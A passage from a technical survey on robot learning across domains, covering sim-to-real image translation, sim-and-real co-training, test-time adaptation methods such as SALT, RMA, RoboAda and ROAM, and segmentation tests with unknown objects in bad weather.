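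They did so because translation still sometimes changes the class of an object. Their diffusion model may draw a train where the label map has a bus. The datasets also differ on some labels, such as whether a pickup truck is a truck or a car. In one comparison, using the original labels instead of new ones lowered mean IoU from 72.8% to 59.2%. Relabelling deals with flipped labels after translation, whereas CyCADA's semantic loss is meant to prevent them.

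That comparison used VEIS, a simple synthetic dataset that one person made in a day. Its original images gave a mean IoU of only 34.5%, but the photographs generated from its label maps gave up to 74.4%. This was slightly more than photographs generated from far more realistic datasets gave. The realism of the synthetic images hardly matters with this method, because the diffusion model supplies the appearance.

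Kalšan and colleagues also argue that people can inspect translated images before using them for training, whereas self-training produces nothing comparable to check. Engineers can also draw label maps by hand, and the paper includes photographs generated from three such maps of traffic scenes that do not occur in Cityscapes. This could help engineers train or test a model on a rare scene they have thought of, as long as the existing classes can describe it.

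## Robot grasping with translated simulation images

When translated images are used to train a segmentation network, the translation has to preserve the class of each pixel. For a robot's policy, it also has to preserve the exact positions of objects, because the right movement depends on them. A slight shift would not harm a digit classifier, since a handwritten 3 is still a 3 after it moves, but it can make a grasping example wrong. Suppose a simulated gripper closes around a cup and lifts it, and the simulator records a success. If the translator draws the cup 5 cm further left, the example teaches the policy that closing the gripper beside a cup will lift it. If the translator leaves the cup out, the policy learns to grip an empty patch of the bin.

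Cycle consistency doesn't rule out these errors, just as it didn't prevent flipped digits in CyCADA. Rao, Harris and colleagues (2020) point out in *RL-CycleGAN* that the translated image can also carry hidden information about the original. A cup can therefore vanish from the translated image and reappear in the reconstruction.

*Using Simulation and Domain Adaptation to Improve Efficiency of Deep Robotic Grasping* (Bousmalis, Irpan and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early remedy called GraspGAN. Its translator must also reproduce a mask that marks the arm, the bin and the objects in the simulated image. Bousmalis and colleagues ran more than 25,000 physical test grasps on 36 objects that were absent from training. With unlabelled real images, their method did about as well as training on 939,777 labelled real samples. But the mask is specific to grasping, so someone would have to decide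 again which parts of the scene matter for another task.

### Six value estimates that must agree

RL-CycleGAN replaces the mask with a Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the expected return from taking action a when the camera shows image s. In grasping, that return is roughly the chance that the attempt will succeed.

As in CyCADA, G translates simulated images into realistic ones and H does the reverse. A simulated image x produces the triple x, G(x) and H(G(x)), and a real image y produces y, H(y) and G(H(y)). Each triple should show one scene in three versions, so the same action should have the same value in all three. One Q-function evaluates the images in simulated style and another evaluates those in realistic style. If the values for a triple are q₁, q₂ and q₃, the consistency loss is

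(q₁ − q₂)² + (q₁ − q₃)² + (q₂ − q₃)².

Suppose a simulated gripper is about to close on a cup, and this action has a value of 0.9. The translator deletes the cup from the image, which lowers the value to 0.2, and the return translator restores it. The cycle loss is close to zero, but the consistency loss is 0.49 + 0 + 0.49 = 0.98. A change in lighting that doesn't affect the grasp adds nothing to the consistency loss.

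The loss compares values only for the action recorded with each image. If the gripper is reaching left and the translation deletes a cup on the far right, the value may hardly change, so the loss catches that error only when other examples involve the cup.

The Q-functions train alongside the translators on simulated and recorded real grasps. Rao and colleagues found two ways this can fail. If a Q-function outputs the same value for every input, the consistency loss is low but meaningless. And when a single optimisation adjusted all the networks together, the translators seemed to compute the value and encode it in the image, so the Q-functions only had to decode it. The remedy was to update only the translators with the consistency loss and only the Q-functions with the reinforcement-learning loss. They then froze the translator and trained a new Q-function from scratch for the robot to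 use.

### Results on two robots

In the first test, four Kuka arms picked objects from metal bins. Each arm had six objects unseen in training and made 102 grasp attempts, dropping the object back into the bin after each success. The grasping policies were trained only on simulated episodes, but the translators had been trained on 580,000 real ones.

| Training images | Successful grasps |
|---|---|
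| Simulation only | 21% |
| Simulation with random variation in appearance | 37% |
| Translated by a plain generative adversarial network (GAN) | 29% |
| Translated by CycleGAN | 61% |
| Translated by GraspGAN | 63% |
| Translated by RL-CycleGAN | 70% |

The simulation-only policy succeeded 95% of the time in simulation. The plain GAN, which has a discriminator but no cycle loss, deleted and added objects and blurred the gripper's position. It did worse than random variation, so realistic images can be less useful than unrealistic ones with the objects in the right places.

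If the 408 attempts were independent, the standard error would be about 2.3 points. CycleGAN and GraspGAN would be indistinguishable, and RL-CycleGAN would lead GraspGAN by about two standard errors. But the attempts involved at most 24 different objects, so the true uncertainty is larger. RL-CycleGAN also had an advantage over CycleGAN because its Q-functions learned from the outcomes of real grasps as well as the images.

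Rao and colleagues then added real grasps to the policy's training data. With 5,000 real grasps, adding translated simulation data raised the success rate from 15% to 75%. With 28,000, the rate rose from 16% to 86%, and with 580,000, from 87% to 94%. These gains combine the effects of adding simulation data and translating it.

The second robot, which picked rubbish out of bins, gives a cleaner comparison because its baseline already mixed real episodes with untranslated simulation. With 80,000 real episodes, translation raised its success rate from 36% to 95% over 108 grasps. When the robot stood at varying positions in front of three bins, the rate rose from 33% to 93%.

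Translation can also run in the opposite direction. In *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim*, James, Wohlhart and colleagues (2018) trained a network to turn simulated scenes with random textures and lighting into plain ones. On the robot, the same network turned camera images into plain simulated scenes, which the policy had been trained to handle. This method also reached 70% on unseen objects without real training data, and 91% after 5,000 real grasps. Its drawback is that the translator must process every camera image while the robot works, whereas the RL-CycleGAN translator is needed only in training.

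### RetinaGAN

An RL-CycleGAN translator is specific to the task whose Q-values it was trained to preserve. *RetinaGAN* (Ho, Rao and colleagues, 2020) instead uses an object detector, which can serve several tasks. The detector is first trained on labelled simulated images and on real photographs of recycling stations and desks, then kept fixed. A loss penalises differences in the positions and classes of the objects it detects in an original image, its translation, and the translation back to the original domain.

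The main test was to pick up a specified cup, can or bottle from a bin, with 90 attempts per method. The success rate was 18.9% with simulation only, 67.8% with CycleGAN, 68.9% with RL-CycleGAN and 80.0% with RetinaGAN. RetinaGAN's lead over RL-CycleGAN is about 1.7 standard errors. Ho and colleagues had trained RL-CycleGAN on grasping any object, which may have put it at a disadvantage at grasping a specified one.

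They then reused the translator, with no new real data, for pushing an upright tea bottle to a marked spot. The policy succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with none for the simulation-only policy. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and a true rate of 60% would be compatible with this result.

In the last task, a robot on wheels had to push open a conference-room door and drive through. Ho and colleagues needed a new translator for this task but kept the same detector. Over 30 attempts, success was 75% with a mixture of real and untranslated simulated demonstrations, and 76.7% when they added images from one RetinaGAN translator. With images from three separately trained translators, success was 93.3%, or 96.6% when the policy used no real demonstrations. Ho and colleagues suggest that the three translators helped by rendering the same scene with different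 lighting and colours. They judged policies trained with plain CycleGAN too risky to run because its images had distorted the structure of the rooms, so it is unclear how much the detector contributed.

### Joint training on simulated and real data

Many newer methods do without translation. In joint training, often called co-training, one policy learns from simulated and real demonstrations at once, by minimising

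α × (loss on simulated data) + (1 − α) × (loss on real data).

The real demonstrations train the policy to act on real images, and the simulated ones cover many more situations. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this combination on six tasks with a robot arm and a humanoid. Average success was 45.3% with 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task and no simulated data. Adding simulations built to resemble the tasks raised it to 81.1%, and adding a large existing simulated dataset as well raised it to 83.2%. Adding only the existing dataset raised it to 76.8%, even though that dataset wasn't designed for these tasks.

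The balance between the two kinds of data strongly affects the success rate. On one humanoid task, the success rate peaked at 95% when α was 99%, and fell to as low as 60% at higher values of α.

Plain joint training does not ensure that a simulated image and a real image of the same situation get similar features. *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses optimal transport to encourage this similarity. The method matches simulated examples to real ones so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, where the distance for each pair is the distance between image features plus the distance between arm poses. Training then pulls the features of matched pairs together. Including pose discourages matches between images in which the arm is doing different things, which reduces the risk of aligning the wrong examples.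 The method can also leave examples unmatched, since most simulated situations have no counterpart in a small set of real demonstrations.

Cheng and colleagues tested image-based policies on textures and starting positions that appeared in the simulated data but not in the real demonstrations. Their method averaged 40% success, compared with 10% for plain joint training on both kinds of data and zero for training on either kind alone.

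A later comparison found no such advantage. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 30 real trials for each combination of method, task and mixing ratio. Using each method's best ratio for each task, which inflates every method's average, plain joint training succeeded in an average of 15.3 of 30 trials and optimal transport in 14.3. Averaged over all three ratios, the figures are 11.6 and 11.7. This is not an exact replication, because Lei and colleagues left out the step that puts similar trajectories in the same training batch, which Cheng and colleagues found important.

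Lei and colleagues argue that aligning the features of simulated and real images too closely can do harm. If the features are identical, the policy can't distinguish simulation from reality, although differences in friction or weight may call for different movements. Their method labels each example as simulated or real and aligns only the remaining features. It succeeded in 21 of 30 trials with the best ratios and averaged 16.3 successes over all ratios.

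### Rendering simulated video with generative models

Other recent methods still translate simulation, but with large models that generate video. The translator in *RoboRender* (Huang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) receives a depth video, which records the distance from the camera to each point, so it doesn't have to infer the positions of objects from a simulated picture. It also receives images of the robot and a text prompt describing the scene's appearance. The simulator's actions then serve as labels for the generated video.

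Huang and colleagues tested policies on eight real tasks, with 10 trials each. Average success was 10% with raw simulation, 20% with randomised textures and lighting, and 71% with generated video. The largest gains were in opening a drawer and a fridge, where the new method succeeded in 9 and 7 of 10 trials and the two simulation baselines never succeeded. They also tried video from Cosmos-Transfer2.5, a general-purpose translator from NVIDIA, and the resulting policies opened the drawer in 3 trials and the fridge in none.

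As with the three RetinaGAN translators, variety in appearance helped. Policies trained on half of the simulated trajectories for the two opening tasks never succeeded with one video per trajectory, but succeeded 65% of the time with two videos made with different prompts.

To teach the policy to ignore clutter, RoboRender can also blank out a patch of the depth video and generate an extra object there. In four pick-and-place tasks, real clutter lowered success from 80% to about 68% with RoboRender and from 70% to about 33% with randomised simulation.

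*DemoFoundry* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) automates the simulation too. An agent based on GPT-6 Astra reconstructs a scene from a photograph and writes a program that performs the task in simulation. A video model then renders the result. This model was trained on 1,884 real videos paired with matching simulations, so it had a correct translation for each simulated video and did not need cycle consistency.

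Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion policy and π0.5, which is a pretrained vision-language-action model. The table gives average success over three tasks on a physical two-armed robot, with 30 trials per task.

| Demonstrations for each task | Diffusion policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 simulated | 12.2% | 27.8% |
| 50 simulated, rendered as realistic video | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| 50 real | 48.9% | 62.2% |
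| 50 real and 100 simulated | 47.8% | 63.3% |
| 50 real and 100 rendered | 72.2% | 82.2% |

The rendered demonstrations were almost as useful as the same number of real ones. Adding raw simulation to the real data did not help, whereas Maddukuri and colleagues found large gains from doing so. One likely reason for the difference is quantity, since they used at least 1,000 simulated demonstrations per task.

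Wang and colleagues also checked whether the generated videos still matched the simulated actions. Events such as the gripper touching an object occurred within half a second of the right time in 95% of cases, compared with 81% for the same video model before it was trained on the paired videos.

NVIDIA's translators are also used beyond robot arms. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) presents Cosmos-Transfer2.5 as a way to prepare policies for unfamiliar visual conditions, and *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026) applies it to training data for industrial mobile robots. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) describes a newer model designed to translate in real time, so that a policy can act on realistic images while it learns in simulation.

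### What "unseen objects" meant

In the first RL-CycleGAN test, the arm had to lift objects it had not seen before. The simulated objects were random shapes made of joined blocks, so the result is good evidence that grasping can transfer to new shapes. For the second robot, the simulator contained 51 models of items such as cups, bottles and cans, but the test also included objects that were not among them. RetinaGAN's grasping test used only familiar classes of object (cups, cans and bottles), and its three doors had all appeared in the training demonstrations.

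Maddukuri and colleagues went further by testing an arm on eight new categories, including carrots, ladles and sponges, along with new examples of familiar categories. Their matched simulation covered only ten categories, all but one of which also appeared in the real demonstrations, so at least seven of the eight were new to the policy. Its success rate on the whole set was 50% with joint training and 33% with real data alone. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues changed the bottle, background and lighting, but their training data covered all of these variations.

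As in the grasping test with adversarially generated objects, the right response was the same for every object, and no test included an object that the robot should have left alone.

### A translator that meets an unfamiliar object

Suppose a robot that sorts rubbish should leave used syringes where they are and call a person. An engineer adds syringes to the simulator, but the real photographs used to train the discriminator contain none. The translator may therefore be able to lower its loss by deleting the syringe or turning it into something common, such as a plastic fork.

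RL-CycleGAN's loss would penalise swapping a syringe for a fork of similar shape only if the Q-function had learned that picking up a syringe is bad. If the reward is for lifting any object, the two have similar values, so the swap barely changes the loss. RetinaGAN's detector has 59 classes, and if none of them is "syringe", its output may be much the same before and after the swap. The door-opening task gives some reason for optimism, because the doors kept their shape even though the detector was confident only about the robot's arm. Ho and colleagues suggest that the detector's low-confidence outputs may have been enough to preserve the doors, but nobody tested this on an unfamiliar object.

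A depth video would preserve the shape of the syringe, but it wouldn't distinguish a bottle of water from an identical bottle of bleach. In RoboRender, the prompt determines which one appears. Huang and colleagues found that policies using only depth succeeded in 25% of trials on their four pick-and-place tasks with the Franka arm, compared with 68% for policies trained on generated colour video. They attribute the gap to the information colour images give about which object is which.

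If no engineer thinks of syringes, the translator never processes one in training. At run time, most of these methods send the camera image straight to a policy that has learned to pick up whatever is in the bin, but the method of James and colleagues passes it through the translator first. The translator learned to redraw scenes of graspable objects, a tray, a divider, an arm and a background, so it might redraw the syringe as an ordinary object or blend it into the tray. As with aligned features, a runtime monitor could then miss the syringe unless it checked the original camera image.

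## Adapting behaviour while the robot works

CyCADA's developers trained it on thousands of unlabelled photographs of the new conditions before testing it, and they could discard a bad model and start again. A robot that meets new conditions mid-task has only the observations it has gathered so far. These arrive one at a time without labels and depend on what the robot has just done. The robot may also not get a second attempt. *Adapt On-the-Go* (Chen, Chada and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a four-legged robot that damages a leg on a search-and-rescue mission, where nobody can repair it or carry it back to the start.

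Test-time adaptation changes a model, or its choice of behaviour, during deployment, using the data that arrive then. Some versions need more time than the damaged robot has. In *Juno* (2026), a robot arm makes 40 attempts in each new condition, and the policy then adapts offline. Success rose from 40% to 65% with noisy camera images and from 55% to 70% under changing light. This is useful in a workshop, where failed attempts do little harm.

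Within a single attempt, a method can update the network's weights or normalisation statistics, estimate hidden physical conditions, or choose among behaviours the robot has already learned. It can also leave the weights unchanged and give the policy past experience as an extra input. *VLRLA* (2026) does this with earlier interactions and their rewards.

### Updating weights during a task

Many networks rescale their features using means and variances called normalisation statistics. If these come from daytime images, the features of night images may fall outside the usual range, and recomputing the statistics on recent images can bring them back into that range. Kojima and colleagues distinguish this kind of adjustment from test-time training, which updates the model on an auxiliary task that needs no labels. For example, the model can fill in hidden patches of an image and be scored by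 its reconstruction error.

Another common signal is prediction entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each class. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" 60% and "cat" 40%. The entropy is 0.67, and an update that lowers it might move the probabilities to 99% and 1%, where the entropy is 0.06. This helps if the leading answer is usually right. If the picture shows a fox, the update makes the classifier more confident of a wrong answer. (Versions that allow for unknown classes come in the next section.)

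In *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) point out that entropy and similar objectives do not directly supply a target for the sequence of continuous actions a robot policy outputs. Their method, SALT, takes the target from the policy's earlier plan. Many policies predict a chunk of actions, execute the first few and then predict again. If a chunk has six actions and the robot executes three, the remaining three cover the same moments as the first three actions of the next chunk. If the camera blurs between the two predictions, the policy has planned the leftover actions from clear images but must plan the new ones from blurred images.

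SALT trains the policy to produce the leftover actions from the blurred image, predicts the chunk again, and repeats this each time the robot replans. It adjusts only a small set of scaling factors in the network. It starts updating when the image features change more between two plans than they did in normal runs.

Lee and colleagues tested two policies on ten simulated tasks, corrupting the camera images partway through. Adaptation raised SmolVLA's average success rate from 43.9% to 53.2% and GR00T N1.7's from 58.7% to 66.0%. On a physical arm, with digital blur or fog, the lights off or a camera covered, it raised the average task-progress score from 0.49 to 0.61. When the policies trained on their own current predictions instead of the leftover actions, their success rates were 42.9% and 56.8%, slightly worse than with no adaptation. Shifting the leftover actions by as few as four positions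 also removed the gain. If the images were corrupted from the start, SALT made almost no difference, because the policy had never made a plan from clear images.

In *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a reward instead. A separate pretrained model estimates from the camera images how much of the task is complete, and the reward is the change in that estimate. If progress rises from 0.40 to 0.45, the reward is 0.05 and the update makes the last action more likely. The gains were small for OpenVLA, a widely used policy. Success rose from 36.4% to 39.8% in simulated tests that varied the positions of the robot and objects, and from 39.8% to 41.9% in tests that varied their appearance.

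Ji, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *VANE* that an update made while the robot works can change its next actions before anyone knows whether the update helps. A classifier on a fixed set of photographs does not face this risk. They keep each proposed update separate from the running policy and adopt it only if later observations support it. This protects the policy from a bad update, but the robot still has to act while those observations are collected.

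### Imitation learning that continues in use

Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, combine preparation before deployment with updates during use. Their policy first learns from expert demonstrations and a larger dataset of mixed quality, which includes runs with random actions. A discriminator estimates the probability d that an action in a given state came from the expert, and behaviour cloning weights the example by d/(1 − d). An action with d = 0.8 therefore gets a weight of 4, compared with 0.25 for an action with d = 0.2. This gives the policy actions to copy in states the expert never visited, while the most expert-like actions still influence it most.

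While the robot works, a statistical model of the training states scores how familiar each new state is. If the score stays low for more than 20 steps, the robot resumes learning, using its own recent actions as the new mixed-quality data. The discriminator compares these actions with the expert's, and the policy copies the ones that most resemble the expert's.

Yoon and Seo tested this on four simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, and added random noise to the measured state. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. At the strongest noise, ordinary behaviour cloning scored between 1.3 and 10.5, while their policy scored between 38.7 and 62.2 before any online learning. Most of the improvement came from the breadth of the extra data. With only the best-quality part of that data, their policy scored between 3.3 and 12.6.

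Online learning then raised performance further. Running it only after a detected shift worked better than running it all the time, and took about 54% less training time. A policy that copied all its own actions, without the discriminator's weights, got substantially worse. Yoon and Seo address only covariate shift, and noise in a simulated joint sensor is a mild form of it, since the robot's body and task stay the same.

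### Inferring hidden physics

Rapid motor adaptation (RMA) changes no weights in use. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, developed it for a four-legged robot that has to walk on unfamiliar ground. A simulator knows the friction, payload, motor strength and other conditions exactly, as 17 numbers, and training uses them in two phases:

1. An encoder compresses the 17 numbers into a list of eight, called z. Reinforcement learning trains a walking policy that receives z along with the robot's state and its previous action.
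2. A second network, the adaptation module, learns to predict z from the last half second of states and actions. It learns from walks that used its own imperfect predictions, so that it also encounters the stumbles these cause.

The 17 numbers are unknown on the physical robot, so the adaptation module supplies z about ten times a second while the policy acts a hundred times a second. The module can supply z without them because the same command moves a leg differently on oil than on concrete.

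In simulation, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of episodes with RMA, compared with 62.4% for a policy trained by domain randomisation alone and 76.2% for one that received the true z. The test conditions were only slightly wider than those in training, with payloads of up to 7 kg instead of 6 kg. In physical trials, which differed more from training, the robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs and walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70%, although the training terrain had no stairs. The robot had no camera, so its estimate of z changed only once a foot had begun to slip. Kumar and colleagues report that it sometimes failed after sudden drops on stairs or when rocks blocked several of its legs.

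Large policies that plan from camera images can also run into physical changes that the images do not show, such as a weak motor. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the policy's plan unchanged and corrects the commands that carry it out. A network trained on the robot working normally estimates which command would have produced the movement that just occurred if nothing had changed. If the arm moved half as far as it should have, the estimate is half the command actually sent.

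For each direction of movement, the method then weighs three explanations: the robot is unchanged, it scales and offsets every command, or its response depends on its state, such as whether it is holding something heavy. Explanations that predict the next movements well gain weight. Suppose the plan calls for a movement of 1 cm, and the robot is either normal or moves half as far as commanded. If the two are equally likely, a command of 1.2 cm minimises the expected squared error. The best command rises to 1.7 cm if the probability that the robot moves half as far is 90%, and to 2 cm if it is 100%.

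Average success rose from 27.8% to 62.9% across five policies and eleven hidden changes, all in simulation. Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt seven other adaptation methods and compared them with RoboAda on four policies, with and without a hidden change. With a hidden change, RoboAda had the highest success rate on all four policies. The table gives the results for one of these policies and includes three of the seven other methods.

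| Method | Success with a hidden change | Success with no change |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.0% | 95.0% |
| Extra layer that learns during use | 30.2% | 47.5% |
| Estimate from recent history, as in RMA | 44.8% | 90.0% |
| Gradient updates to a learned model of the robot | 52.3% | 81.3% |
| RoboAda | 69.6% | 95.0% |

The last column matters because a robot spends most of its time in ordinary conditions. Gradient updates improved performance by 19 points when conditions had changed but reduced it by 14 when they had not. None of the rival methods was designed for policies that output chunks of actions, so the original versions might do better with the policies they were designed for.

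### Choosing among learned behaviours

An estimate of friction helps only if the policy can use it. Chen and colleagues' method, robust autonomous modulation (ROAM), starts with a set of separate behaviours, such as walking and several kinds of limping, and chooses one at every step. Each behaviour has its own policy, value function and record of the states it visited in training. Since the value functions estimate expected return, the behaviour with the highest value seems the natural choice.

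The difficulty is that each value function learned only from the states its own behaviour visited. The one for normal walking has no data on a robot with a stuck knee, and it may extrapolate from thousands of successful steps to a value that is far too high. ROAM therefore trains the value functions further before deployment, on the loss

(1 − β) × Bellman error + β × classification loss.

The Bellman error is the squared difference between a value and the reward received plus the discounted value of what follows. It ties the values to actual returns. The classification loss treats the values as scores for guessing which behaviour a state came from. For a state s from the record of behaviour j, it is

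−log( exp(Vⱼ(s)) / Σₖ exp(Vₖ(s)) ).

Suppose a state comes from the limping record, and the values are 10 for walking and 9 for limping. The formula gives limping a probability of 27%, so the loss is 1.31. Lowering the loss raises the value of limping and lowers the value of walking. If they reach 10 for limping and 9 for walking, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. Over many states, each behaviour's values stay high in states from its own record and fall in states found only in other behaviours' records. In one of the simulated tests below, the average value of behaviours in their own states stayed at about 779, while their average value in other behaviours' states fell from 746 to 543.

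At each step, the robot computes the value Vᵢ(s) of every behaviour in its current state and samples one with probability proportional to exp(Vᵢ(s)). With two behaviours, a value difference of 1 gives the higher-valued one a 73% chance of being chosen, and a difference of 5 gives it a 99.3% chance. The robot executes one action from the chosen behaviour and then samples again. It can also fine-tune that behaviour with the new data. Fine-tuning uses a copy of the original value function, so the classification loss affects which behaviour the robot selects but not how it carries that behaviour out.

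### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues prove that if a state is rare for behaviour i and common for behaviour j, then for some β below 1 the trained value of i in that state is no higher than that of j. With such a β, the robot will therefore not choose i over j merely because the value of i was overestimated.

The proof treats every state separately, as in a table, and assumes that training has converged without sampling or approximation error and that the behaviours' expected returns differ by a limited amount. Neural networks trained on a finite record meet none of these conditions exactly. Even where the conditions hold, the theorem ranks behaviours by familiarity, which is only a proxy for what works, and it gives no guidance in a state that is new to every behaviour. If the familiar behaviour is the worse one and its value was already overestimated, the added loss makes the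 mistake harder to correct, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ROAM may fail in this case.

The choice of β also matters in practice. In the simulated friction test, the robot needed 7,610 steps on average with β = 0.01, 772 with β = 0.5 and 1,466 with β = 0.9. Too little weight on classification leaves the values inflated, and too much probably weakens their connection to actual returns.

### Frozen joints, slippery feet and roller skates

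In one simulated test, a four-legged Go1 robot had nine limping behaviours, each learned with a different joint frozen. It then had to walk 10 metres with one of three other joints frozen, and the frozen joint changed every 100 steps. In the other test, it had four behaviours, each learned with one slippery foot. During the trial, one or two feet became more slippery than in training, and the condition changed every 50 steps. The robot had at most 10,000 steps to finish.

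| Method | Average steps, changing friction | Average steps, frozen joints |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a single policy | 8,089 | 3,797 |
| ROAM, selection only | 1,268 | 1,565 |
| ROAM, selection and fine-tuning | 1,018 | 1,199 |

Selection alone accounts for 96% of the improvement over fine-tuning in the friction test and 86% in the joint test. The extra benefit of fine-tuning the selected behaviours is within the reported spread, so it could be due to chance. ROAM also took less than half as many steps as RMA, even though RMA had unlimited simulated practice in the training conditions. RMA did worst with frozen joints, where a single policy has to cover very different ways of walking.

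ROAM can still choose a suitable behaviour when it has little data on it, rather than defaulting to the behaviour with the most. When Chen and colleagues cut the record of one suitable behaviour from 40,000 transitions to 5,000, the robot chose it in 53% of steps, down from 78%, and finished almost as fast. A larger repertoire also caused little trouble. With all 13 behaviours from both tests available, the robot averaged 1,141 steps in the friction test and 871 in the joint test.

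The physical Go1 had five behaviours, normal walking and four others learned with one leg joint frozen. It had to pull a 6.2 kg box attached to a back leg, pull a load that varied between 2.4 and 4.2 kg, and move forward with roller skates on its front feet. None of these tasks had occurred in training. The comparison methods were plain walking and a separate classifier that learned from the same records to select behaviours. Each method had three trials per task.

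| Task | Plain walking | Learned classifier | ROAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy luggage | 45.3 s, 2.3 falls | 42.7 s, 3 falls | 25.7 s, 0.7 falls |
| Varying load | 32 s, 1 fall | 28.3 s, 1.3 falls | 24.3 s, 0.3 falls |
| Roller skates | Never finished | 62.3 s, 2.7 falls | 27.3 s, 1 fall |

The fall counts are averages per trial and include readjustments. With three trials, the four-second lead over the classifier on the varying load could easily be luck, but luck is a hard way to explain the differences on roller skates. The robot's choices also make sense. When the box hung from one back leg, ROAM often selected the behaviour learned with a frozen joint in that leg, which pulls mainly with the other three legs.

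The method worked in this example because a limp learned for a stuck knee happened to suit a leg weighed down by luggage. Chen and colleagues write that some situations may be too far from every learned behaviour, and in that case the method has no suitable behaviour to select.

### Whether the signal would change in time

A semantic anomaly can be harmful long before it affects the robot's movements. Whether adaptation helps depends on what the method measures and how it responds when the measurement changes.

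| Signal | Used by | Could a strange object change it before contact? |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between command and movement | RMA, RoboAda | No |
| Value of each behaviour for walking forward | ROAM | No, with the sensors used |
| Familiarity of the state | Yoon and Seo's method | Only if the state includes the object |
| Prediction entropy | Adaptive classifiers | Yes, if the model is unsure of the class |
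| Reconstruction error | Test-time training | Yes, if the object looks unusual |
| Disagreement with the earlier plan | SALT | Yes, if it alters the planned actions |
| Estimated task progress | Liu and colleagues' method | Only if the estimate drops |

The walking robots measured joint angles, body tilt and foot contacts. ROAM's physical robot also had a camera, but used it only to estimate speed. If a cat were asleep in the robot's path, none of these measurements would change until a foot touched it. The contact would then resemble uneven ground, and both methods would search for a way to keep the robot walking. RoboAda might respond even worse if a person's arm blocked the robot's. The robot would move less than commanded, as it does with a weak motor, and the method could respond by sending larger commands. RoboAda limits the size of these commands, but Zhang and colleagues did not test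 this case, and they state that the method does not address changes in the scene.

Image-based signals can change earlier, though not for every anomaly. In the incident with the truck carrying traffic lights, the detector identified the lights correctly, so its entropy may well have been too low to trigger adaptation. An elephant on the road might raise the entropy, but adapting the model to lower it again would only reinforce a wrong label, as self-training can. Reconstruction error has a similar problem, since a model can learn to reconstruct the elephant without learning to brake for it.

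SALT depends on the plan made before the disruption still being right. That is true when a lens fogs over. But if a child's hand reaches into the workspace, the change in the image could trigger updates that train the policy towards the plan it made before the hand was there. It might be better to use that change in image features to stop the arm. A progress reward can also favour unsafe actions. If a robot told to fill a glass picked up a bottle of bleach, the estimated progress would rise as the glass filled.

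Adding a safe behaviour to ROAM's repertoire would not by itself solve this, because the main part of ROAM's reward is 1 at the target speed and 0 when the robot stands still. "Stop and wait" would therefore have a lower value than any behaviour that kept the robot walking steadily forward, even with the cat in its path.

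## Tests with unfamiliar objects and semantic anomalies

The robots that adapted during use coped with slippery feet and fogged cameras, but none of those trials required a robot to leave an object alone. A test with unfamiliar objects has to measure both whether the model recognises them as unfamiliar and how well it handles everything else. Semantic segmentation suits such tests because a single photograph can contain both fog and an unfamiliar object, such as an animal on the road.

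### Street scenes with new weather and new objects

Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generalize or Detect?*, asked whether a segmentation network trained to cope with new conditions can also recognise unknown objects, and whether one trained to recognise unknown objects can also cope with new conditions. All their networks were trained on Cityscapes. One test set, ACDC-POC, has 200 photographs of streets in bad weather or at night, to which an image generator added unfamiliar objects. Another, MUAD, has 240 synthetic driving scenes containing objects such as animals and rubbish bins.

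Each network gives every pixel an uncertainty score and flags those scoring above a threshold as unknown. Average precision is the share of flagged pixels that show an unknown object, averaged over many thresholds. The false-alarm rate in the table is the share of ordinary pixels that the network flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unknown ones.

| Training, tested on ACDC-POC | Mean IoU, familiar classes | Average precision, unknown objects | False-alarm rate |
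|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.9% | 3.9% | 55.5% |
| Random changes to colour and sharpness | 48.6% | 2.1% | 72.8% |
| RobustNet | 47.4% | 4.4% | 62.7% |
| PEBAL | 45.6% | 20.7% | 14.4% |
| RPL | 46.4% | 77.8% | 1.2% |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 54.1% | 82.4% | 1.0% |

Random colour changes and RobustNet, which suppresses features that depend on visual style, are meant to prepare a network for new conditions. Both slightly improved the segmentation of familiar classes but left the network almost unable to pick out unknown objects. In a million-pixel image where unknown objects fill 1% of the pixels, the network without either method would wrongly flag about 550,000 ordinary pixels in order to catch 95% of the unknown-object pixels. Fewer than 2% of the pixels it flagged would show an unknown object, and the share would be even lower with random colour changes.

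PEBAL and RPL learn to detect unknown objects from pictures of things outside the street classes. They detected far more unknown objects than ordinary training did, but their mean IoU was slightly lower. Gao and colleagues found that such networks also become uncertain about familiar objects that look different, such as a car in an unusual colour, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would stop for ordinary cars. Adding random colour changes to detection training gave an average precision of 80.7%, but it lowered the average accuracy per class from 78.6% to 73.1%.

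Gao and colleagues address this by training on images that contain both kinds of shift. They paste the outline of an unknown object into the label map of a Cityscapes photograph and have an image generator redraw the whole scene. A text prompt specifies the place, the weather and the object. An automatic filter then discards images in which the object failed to appear or turned into something familiar.

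The training loss compares the uncertainty u of three kinds of pixel: familiar objects in the original photographs (uᵢ), familiar objects in the redrawn images (u_c), and unknown objects (uₒ). It penalises the network if uₒ does not exceed both uᵢ and u_c by set margins, or if u_c rises too far above uᵢ. A car in fog should therefore get about the same uncertainty score as a car in sunshine, and a chair on the road a higher score than either. Training first adjusts only the part of the network that computes uncertainty, then adjusts the features as well.

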